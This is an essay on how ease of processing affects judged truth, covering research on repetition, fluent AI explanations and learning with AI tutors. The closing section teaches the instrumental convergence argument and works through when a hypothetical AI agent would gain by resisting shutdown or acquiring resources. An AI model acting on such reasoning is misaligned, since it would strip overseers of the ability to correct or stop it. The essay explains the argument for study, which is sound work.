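If ease itself makes statements seem true, other ways of making them easier to process should have the same effect. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", on a white background. Some were in highly visible blue or red, and others in fainter green, yellow or light blue. Students judged the fainter statements true at about chance level and the highly visible ones true more often. The difference was small (d =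 0.13), but it became a standard argument for the fluency account because the students hadn't seen the statements before.

The idea that statements seem truer when high contrast makes them easier to read has not held up well. In *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, Aktepe and Heck (2025) ran two online experiments on a later version of this idea, which says that a statement seems truer when it is unexpectedly easy to read after several hard ones. People read the high-contrast statements faster, so the manipulation did make reading easier, but neither contrast nor a sudden change in contrast affected judged truth. After combining their results with the published studies, Aktepe and Heck concluded that the effect of contrast may be less robust than researchers had thought.

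Rhyme can also make a statement seem truer. In *Birds of a feather flock conjointly (?)* (2000), McGlone and Tofighbakhsh asked people how accurately unfamiliar sayings describe human behaviour. People rated "What sobriety conceals, alcohol reveals" as more accurate than the same saying ending in "unmasks". The advantage shrank when the experimenters cautioned people to separate a saying's poetic form from its meaning. Rhyme may make a sentence easier to process, but it also makes it sound like a traditional proverb, which people may reasonably expect to contain some truth.

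The evidence that concrete wording makes statements seem truer is weaker. Hansen and Wänke (2010) reported that people were more likely to believe trivia written in concrete language than in abstract language. Henderson, Vallée-Tourangeau and Simons repeated the experiment twice, with large samples and a preregistered plan, in *The Effect of Concrete Wording on Truth Judgements* (2019). The effects were 0.08 and 0.11 standard deviations, both smaller than the original and neither distinguishable from zero. In her doctoral thesis, *Dispelling illusions of truth* (2021), Henderson takes this as a reason to doubt other truth effects that depend on subtle changes in presentation.

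There is strong evidence that repeating a statement makes people judge it truer, but only weak evidence that a legible colour or vivid phrasing does the same. This doesn't refute the fluency account, because having read a statement before may make it much easier to process than a change of colour can. But results about repetition are poor evidence for claims about good typography or style.

### When people already know the answer

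In 2015 Lisa Fazio and colleagues found that repetition raised belief even in statements that contradicted what people knew, such as "The fastest land animal is the leopard". They concluded that people can rely on how easily they process a statement even when they know better. Researchers had long assumed that repetition matters only when people don't know whether a statement is true.

Part of their argument came from comparing two models of how people decide. Let *K* be the chance that a person retrieves the relevant knowledge, *F* the chance of going by ease, and *G* the chance of guessing "true" when there is nothing else to go on. The two models give different chances of calling a false statement true:

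- If ease comes first, the chance is F + (1 − F)(1 − K)G. People who go by ease say "true" without consulting their memory.
- If knowledge comes first, the chance is (1 − K)[F + (1 − F)G]. Ease matters only when people fail to retrieve the answer.

Repetition increases *F*. If someone is certain to retrieve the right answer (*K* = 1), their chance of relying on ease is still *F* in the ease-first model, so repetition can mislead them. In the knowledge-first model, that chance is zero. The ease-first model fitted Fazio's data better.

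Shechter and Klauer challenge this conclusion in *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025). They point out that the original knowledge-first model could not separate the effects of ease from those of guessing. It also assumed that people recognize a falsehood as readily as a truth. But a true statement closely matches what is in memory, while to recognize a false one, people must recall the right fact and notice the conflict. After Shechter and Klauer revised both models, the models performed about equally well on seven earlier data sets. They also argue that many of Fazio's "known" falsehoods were not well known, because a statement could count as known even if only 60% of a separate group answered correctly.

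They then ran two experiments with 324 people in total. The first included falsehoods so implausible that almost everyone should reject them. Repetition increased belief by d = 0.37 for true statements, 0.25 for plausible falsehoods and 0.17 for implausible ones. Only the knowledge-first model fitted these results well. In the second, people saw a helpful or irrelevant fact before each statement. For example, they might be reminded that helicopters need fuel and gliders do not before seeing the claim that a helicopter is an airplane without an engine. Helpful facts made people much more accurate but did not reduce the effect of repetition. Both models fitted these results poorly, though the knowledge-first model again did better. Both predict that repetition will affect false statements more than true ones, but it affected true statements more.

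These results favour the view that knowledge comes first, but they don't settle the matter, because they come from only two experiments and neither model explains one of those well. The two views also differ less in practice than in theory. Even on the knowledge-first view, people rely on ease of processing whenever they fail to recall what they know, and repetition slightly raised belief even in the implausible falsehoods.

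### When ease is good evidence

Whether it is a mistake to rely on ease depends on whether true statements really are easier to process than false ones in a given setting. Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a claim after new evidence, shows how much ease should count:

P(true | easy) = P(easy | true) × P(true) / P(easy)

In an invented example, 60% of the statements a person meets are true, and 70% of the true ones but only 50% of the false ones are easy to read. Easy true statements then make up 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42 of the total, and easy false ones make up 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20. An easy statement is therefore true with probability 0.42/0.62, or about 0.68, compared with 0.60 for all statements. In this example, ease is weak but useful evidence of truth.

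If true and false statements read equally easily, because the same skilled writer or language model has polished them all, the probability that a statement is true stays at 0.60 however easy it is to read. Most experiments on repetition create this situation on purpose. Henderson, Simons and Barr made half of the repeated statements and half of the new ones true, so familiarity carried no information about whether a statement was true.

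Ease can even be evidence against a statement. If 60% of statements are true, and 50% of the true ones and 70% of the false ones read easily, perhaps because someone is repeating the false ones as propaganda, then an easy statement has only a 0.30/0.58, or about 52%, chance of being true. The people who learned in the laboratory to distrust easy statements were responding sensibly to conditions like these. They learned this from feedback, which a reader of an unfamiliar subject usually lacks.

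## Judging fluent AI text and one's own grasp of alignment arguments

Smooth prose from a human writer is some evidence of knowledge, because people who don't understand a subject often write about it vaguely. It is weaker evidence when it comes from a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A model learns by predicting the next word in huge amounts of text, and its developers then train it further to give answers that people prefer. Both steps favour readable sentences, so the model writes smoothly whether or not it is right. Ease of reading is then a poor clue to truth, as in the earlier example where true and false statements read equally well.

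Readers may still have good reason to believe an AI answer, since current models are very accurate on many kinds of question. The evidence for that accuracy is the models' record on similar questions, not how well an answer reads.

### Longer answers and doubtful wording

A language model assigns probabilities to possible answers, but readers normally don't see these probabilities. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared them with readers' confidence. Across two experiments, 301 people each saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers chose many hard questions, so the models got only 50% to 63% right.

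The models' own probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better than the readers' estimates did. Given one right and one wrong answer, the model assigned the right one a higher probability about 75% to 78% of the time. Readers who saw the models' ordinary explanations gave the right one a higher estimate only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

In the second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. Longer explanations raised readers' confidence but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong. Resolution, which measures that ability, was 54% with long explanations and 57% when readers saw only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure". Wording that expressed doubt lowered confidence considerably. The researchers then reanalysed only the cases where the wording happened to match the model's probability,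 and found that readers' calibration and resolution were both better.

The models tested, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, are old, and newer ones make fewer mistakes. But the length finding is about how readers respond to long answers, which a more accurate model does not by itself change.

### Explanations and false trust

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied people who could follow an explanation but usually could not check the answer themselves. They gave high-school graduates eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, along with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned a small bonus for each correct judgment. The five groups of 25 differed in what accompanied the answer. A reasoning trace is the text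 a model produces while working towards its answer. False trust is the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
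| Points for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues write that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments increased false trust, but in their own figures false trust was highest in the group that saw no explanation. Reasoning traces led people to accept more right answers and almost the same number of wrong ones. Only one-sided arguments led people to accept more wrong answers, by about four points.

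People who saw arguments for and against an answer accepted the fewest wrong answers. The researchers' explanation is that competing arguments give readers something to weigh, whereas a reasoning summary leads them towards a single conclusion. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak because each group judged only about 100 wrong answers. Chance could easily produce a difference of four or seven points, and the main text reports no significance tests.

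The results also varied with what people already knew. When participants said they knew the answer to a problem, they judged the AI correctly 80% of the time without an explanation, 79% with a reasoning summary and 62% with points for and against. The figures were 47%, 52% and 64% when they thought they might solve it given more time, and 47%, 57% and 57% when they could not solve it. Points for and against therefore seemed most useful to people with partial knowledge, though these subgroups are smaller still.

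The result most relevant to fluency is that people gave too much weight to whether a reasoning trace helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They accepted 87% of the answers when they found the trace helpful, compared with 36% when they did not. The published figures imply that about 55% of the answers with "helpful" traces were right, compared with 44% of the others. When the explanation gave points for and against, people accepted 60% of the answers if they found it helpful and 51% if they did not, while about 53% and 43% were right. In that case, the feeling of being helped affected their judgments about as much as it should have.

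### Feeling that one understands a model

In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people seven charts of what had influenced a predictive model, such as a heatmap of a possible fault on a circuit board. Each person rated the charts both with and without a text explanation written by GPT-5.6 Sol. Agreement with the statement "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 without the text to 3.96 with it, on a five-point scale, and trust in the prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01.

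Truss and colleagues did not test whether people understood the charts. They acknowledge that the text may have helped people understand them or may only have given them the illusion that they did. The text also gave people reasons for trust that have nothing to do with ease. In the explanation of the circuit-board heatmap, for instance, people read that such heatmaps had helped inspectors find 93% of defects instead of 82%.

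Predicting what a model will do is a harder test of understanding. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 participants saw GPT-4's answer to a yes/no question and guessed how it would answer an altered version. They guessed again after reading the model's explanation of its first answer. Their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Some of the added confidence may come from having a second look.

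The explanations did contain usable information, since AI models attempting the same task improved by roughly 15 to 30 percentage points when given them. People benefited most when an explanation stated a rule that also covered the altered question. This is some evidence against dismissing models' explanations altogether, though human readers' confidence rose much more than their performance.

### Learning with AI tools

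Research on AI tutors often measures only how much students feel they have learned. In *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did*, Kobler, Clemson and colleagues (2026) found that nine of the ten recent papers they reviewed, all of which tested AI tutors with real students, relied on satisfaction surveys and self-reported learning.

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students could use AI tools in a randomly chosen half of the computer labs. They then rated their knowledge from 0 to 10 and took a test without AI. Students who had studied without AI scored 56.3% on average. Access to AI raised scores by 7.2 percentage points but had no detectable effect on how much students thought they knew. On a new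 test a week later, the advantage was 3.9 points, which was not quite statistically significant.

In this experiment, AI helped students learn more without making them feel that they had. But students with AI access broke the rules of the first test more often. Leaving out rule-breakers reduced the benefit from 0.28 standard deviations to between 0.15 and 0.27, depending on how the researchers identified them.

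In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) also found no illusion. Their 704 participants practised fractions and predicted their scores on a test they would take without help. People with an AI assistant did better in practice (77% against 68%) and about the same on the test (62% against 65%). The researchers detected no difference between the groups in how accurately people predicted their scores.

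Other experiments suggest that AI can make students overconfident. Bastani and colleagues gave some of roughly 1,000 high-school students unrestricted access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. According to *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), access raised practice scores by 48% but lowered scores by 17% on a later exam taken without AI. Maier and colleagues add that the students did not recognize the decline. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) reports an experiment with 85 participants that compared a standard assistant with three designed to prompt more thought. Participants who used the standard assistant had a strong sense of understanding but learned the least.

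These results may differ because students left different amounts of the thinking to the AI. Maier's assistant gave a complete answer only when asked, and fewer than 40% of those with the basic version ever asked for one. Those who asked more frequently scored lower on the test. Contractor and Reyes found that gains faded for students who had AI write for them. Both patterns fit the idea that students learn less when a tool does the work. But students chose how to use the tools, and weaker students may have asked for more answers.

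### Separating ease from length, tone and trust

None of these experiments changed ease of reading alone. A long explanation is no easier to read than a short one, so it probably affects confidence for another reason, such as a belief that longer answers reflect more knowledge. Readers who see "I am not sure" can lower their confidence without finding the text harder to read, because the phrase is information about the answer.

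Trust in the source may also play a part. In Truss and colleagues' experiment, the explanations raised trust more among people who used AI more often, perhaps because they already trusted text written by AI. The mere presence of an explanation might matter too. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) found that adding text, whatever its content, raised confidence in a task about energy forecasts. Their judges were AI models, however, so this is not evidence about human readers.

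The AI experiments show that readers respond to length and expressions of doubt, but they don't measure the added effect of smooth wording. To test that, an experimenter could give people clear and clumsy versions of the same claims, keeping the length, stated confidence and named author the same. The earlier lecturer experiments did something similar for speech, though they varied other things besides ease.

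### Trying to explain

A reader can also mistake ease for understanding when studying alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. Someone may follow a well-written essay line by line and finish able to recognize its terms but not to reason with them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on alignment, described this kind of mistake in his 2007 post "Guessing the Teacher's Password". In his example, a teacher shows students a metal plate beside a radiator, and the side facing away from the radiator is warmer. Asked why, a student suggests "heat conduction" because the teacher has used that phrase in class, not because it explains what happened. In "Double Illusion of Transparency", from the same year, Yudkowsky added that the writer may wrongly think an explanation was clear while the reader wrongly thinks they understood it, so neither has a reason to check.

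In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate their understanding of everyday devices, such as zips and locks, then to write out step by step how the devices worked, and then to rate their understanding again. People's ratings fell after they tried to explain the devices. The researchers called this the *illusion of explanatory depth*, the belief that one can explain how something works until one tries. The drop was larger for devices than for facts such as the names of capital cities.

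In 2013, Philip Fernbach and colleagues extended the method to political policies and reported that explaining how a policy would work lowered people's ratings of their understanding and made their opinions less extreme. When Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio repeated the experiments in 2021, the ratings fell again but opinions did not change. The effect on self-rated understanding therefore looks more dependable than the effect on opinions.

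A lower rating of one's own understanding is not necessarily more accurate, so it helps to compare ratings with a test. Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer (2025) did this in *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding* with physics students who watched explainer videos. In their first study, with 244 students, those who applied the content to a new situation had less false confidence immediately afterwards than those who only watched the video. In the second, with 175 students, simple recall tasks worked about as well in the long run. Students who knew less physics beforehand were more prone to the illusion.

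This evidence concerns devices, policies and school physics. Applying it to alignment arguments is a reasonable inference, because readers of these arguments must also understand how several parts produce a result.

### Testing one's grasp of an argument

One well-known alignment argument is that agents with very different goals have reason to gain resources and avoid shutdown. Steve Omohundro set out a version of it in 2008, and Nick Bostrom later called it the instrumental convergence thesis. An agent trying to cure a disease and one trying to make paper clips could both use money and computing power, and neither can keep working after someone switches it off.

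The argument is easy to follow on the page. To test their grasp of it, readers can first rate their understanding from 1 to 7 and predict how many of the premises they will be able to state the next day. The prediction is useful because they can compare it directly with the result. A day later, with the text closed, they write the premises down. The delay matters for the same reason as in delayed judgments of learning, since the answer is no longer in view. One reasonable version has four premises:

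- The agent chooses actions according to how well they serve its goal.
- Having more resources and continuing to run would make success more likely.
- The agent can recognize this and is able to act on it.
- The benefits outweigh the costs, and nothing in the goal counts against acting this way.

The reader then drops each premise in turn and says what fails. If the agent does not choose actions by their effects on a goal, the argument gives it no reason to do anything. If it already has everything its goal requires, it has no reason to gain more resources. An agent that does not know it can be switched off will not try to prevent it, even if staying on would help it achieve its goal. An agent whose goal includes accepting shutdown may have a stronger reason to comply than to resist.

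Finally, the reader applies the argument to a case the text did not cover, such as an agent that cares only about sorting some files in the next ten minutes. Let *p* be its chance of success if it keeps running, *q* its chance if someone shuts it down, and *c* the chance of success it would lose by spending effort on resisting. If resistance would work, the agent has reason to resist only when:

p − q > c

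Suppose an agent with a short-lived goal has a 0.95 chance of success if it keeps running (*p*), and resisting shutdown would reduce that chance by 0.05 (*c*). If the shutdown is due tomorrow, the agent will already have finished or failed, so its chance of success without resisting (*q*) is also 0.95 and it gains nothing by resisting. If the shutdown is due in two minutes, *q* might be only 0.10. Resisting would then prevent a loss of 0.85 while causing a loss of 0.05. Resources work similarly, because an extra computer that would help now is worthless if it arrives in an hour. A short-lived goal therefore limits when the argument applies but does not defeat it. A reader who answers only "instrumental convergence" or "short-term goals are safe" has repeated a phrase without explaining this.

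Readers who do badly on this test may have understood the argument but forgotten a premise. They can check by reopening the text and trying the last two tasks again. If they can now say what each premise contributes and work through the new case, the problem was probably memory; otherwise, they probably never understood the argument. Marking is also harder than for word pairs, because people can divide the same argument into premises in different ways. Someone who knows the argument well can help with marking, and so can a chatbot. But the chatbot's verdict will also read smoothly, so the reader should check its reasons.

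Doing well shows that a reader understands the argument, not that the argument is true or that it describes any particular AI system. A text can be hard because its idea is difficult, the reader lacks background or the author wrote it badly, so difficulty alone is no reason to think the argument is deep, true or wrong.
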